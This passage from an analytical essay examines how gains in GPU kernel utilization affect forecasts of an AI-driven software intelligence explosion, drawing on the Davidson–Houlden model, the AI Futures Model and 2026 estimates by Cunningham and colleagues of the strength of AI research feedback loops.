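The estimate of r starts from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Davidson and Houlden double this figure because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, then raise it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then reduce it to 3 because experiment compute would no longer grow, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new scales of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because ideas will be harder to find by 2030. Several of these adjustments are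 guesses, and most are larger than the correction for utilization in the earlier example, where r fell from 1.07 to 1.00.

Their simulations give a roughly 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and a 20% chance that at least ten do. They equate three years of progress with a thousandfold increase in effective compute. A 2.5-fold gain from utilization is much smaller, between 2.5% and 7% of their estimate of the room for software improvement.

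A one-time gain could still make the explosion faster. In the model, doubling the initial pace of research makes the explosion happen twice as fast. If utilization rose by a factor of 2.5 at the start and improved both cognitive labour and experiments, research would go about 1.7 times as fast. Three years of progress that would have taken 12 months would then take about seven. If the gain arrived after eight months, it would shorten only the last four, to a little over two. Either change would give people much less warning, but both are well within the uncertainty about the initial speedup, which ranges from a quarter of the median to four times it.

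It also matters where a forecaster counts the gain. Davidson and Houlden say that software doubles when the same compute can run twice as many copies of an AI, which includes gains from better kernels. But they estimate r from studies of training FLOP, which exclude those gains. Their estimate of the room for improvement, which compares AI training with human learning, also excludes them.

As in *GATE*, counting a kernel gain as software would slow later progress in the simulation. The simulation's r falls steadily as software approaches its limits. If r starts at 1.2 with software 11 OOMs from its limits, it reaches 1 after about 1.8 OOMs of software progress, and progress then starts to slow. A kernel gain of 0.4 OOM would use up more than a fifth of this accelerating phase. Multiplying L and C by the gain and leaving S unchanged avoids the problem.

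### The AI Futures Project's model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, distinguishes three inputs to software progress: coding, compute for experiments, and "research taste", the ability to choose good research directions and learn from results. The December 2025 description has no separate term for utilization. A forecaster could represent better kernels as extra compute for experiments, training and AI workers. The extra experiments could be valuable in this model, where further improvements in coding automation matter less and less because limited experiment compute holds the project back.

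The group's previous model mistakenly treated a level effect as a growth effect. It implicitly assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research and kept it there, software would improve twice as fast forever. That would be true only if ideas didn't get harder to find. In the new model, the rate of improvement rises at first and then falls back as researchers use up the easier ideas. This correction, together with lower estimates of how much early AI speeds up research, pushed back the group's median forecast for a superhuman coder by about two years. Including compute for experiments added roughly another year.

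Modeling a faster kernel as a permanent increase in the growth rate of software would be the same mistake applied to utilization. In the toy equation, a faster kernel has that effect only if r is exactly 1 and the stock of chips is constant.

AI Futures Project is less confident than Davidson and Houlden that software progress can accelerate without more compute. At its median settings, once AI has automated all AI research and only research taste is improving, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. But in 38% of its simulations, the doublings get faster. A utilization gain would delay the slowdown if doublings were getting slower, and would make the explosion arrive sooner if they were getting faster.

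### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop's strength in September 2026. They call progress a "self-sustaining acceleration" if it can speed up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. This requires:

returns to research × response of research to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The toy equation rests on the assumption that doubling software is as good as doubling the number of AI researchers, so the product of the last two terms is 1 and the condition reduces to an r above 1.

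Cunningham and colleagues get 1 for the first term by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs, both about threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks. On this index, the third term is about 6.5. Progress would therefore sustain its own acceleration if each additional index point raised research productivity by more than about 15%.

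Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure is at most 9% per point. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent model made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and they cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

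The product of the three terms plays the same role as r in the formula for an amplified level effect. The next table uses this product to estimate how much doubling utilization would eventually change effective compute if chip stocks kept growing.

| Rise in research productivity over 16 points | Rise per point | Strength of the loop | A doubling of utilization becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4× | 2% | 0.14 | 2.2× |
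| 2× | 4% | 0.28 | 2.6× |
| 4× | 9% | 0.56 | 4.9× |

The lower rows probably overstate the feedback, because people's productivity is only one part of research, but the table also ignores the benefit of faster experiments. If these estimates are roughly right, the loop in 2026 was strong enough to increase a gain in utilization somewhat, but not to turn it into permanently faster growth.

That conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also list a recent estimate of tenfold a year for all algorithmic improvement combined. Using it instead of threefold would double the returns to research and lower the threshold from 15% to about 7% per point, just under the 9% that follows from Anthropic's survey. With a twofold rise in productivity, the loop would still fall well short. A faster rise in research inputs would lower the returns and raise the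 threshold, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The loop is probably getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite an Anthropic test in which its models' choices in AI research beat people's 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Two of the coauthors wrote in a July note for METR (2026) that the evidence for bottlenecks was not overwhelming and that they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

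### Growth spurts

Gains in kernel efficiency could make the feedback loop look stronger than it is. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with software whose results are easy to check, such as code for running models, and less with designing new architectures. Progress on the easily checked software could then speed up for a while and stall, which they call a "growth spurt". Kernel efficiency is one of their examples because it has limited room to improve.

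Amdahl's law implies that a spurt can also stall before it reaches a ceiling. If two steps each take half of the compute needed to train a model and AI improves only one of them, the whole process can become at most twice as efficient. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several researchers have observed that such agents have so far found only the easiest improvements, the low-hanging fruit.

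A spurt would show all the usual signs of a self-sustaining acceleration. AI would be writing the code, each model would be better at it than the last, and efficiency would be rising faster than before. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year and AI raises utilization from 40% to 60% in one of those years. The time needed to train a model to a fixed score on the same chips would fall by a factor of 4.5 that year instead of 3. Another 1.5-fold gain in utilization the next year would bring it to 90%, which is more than an H100 can sustain.
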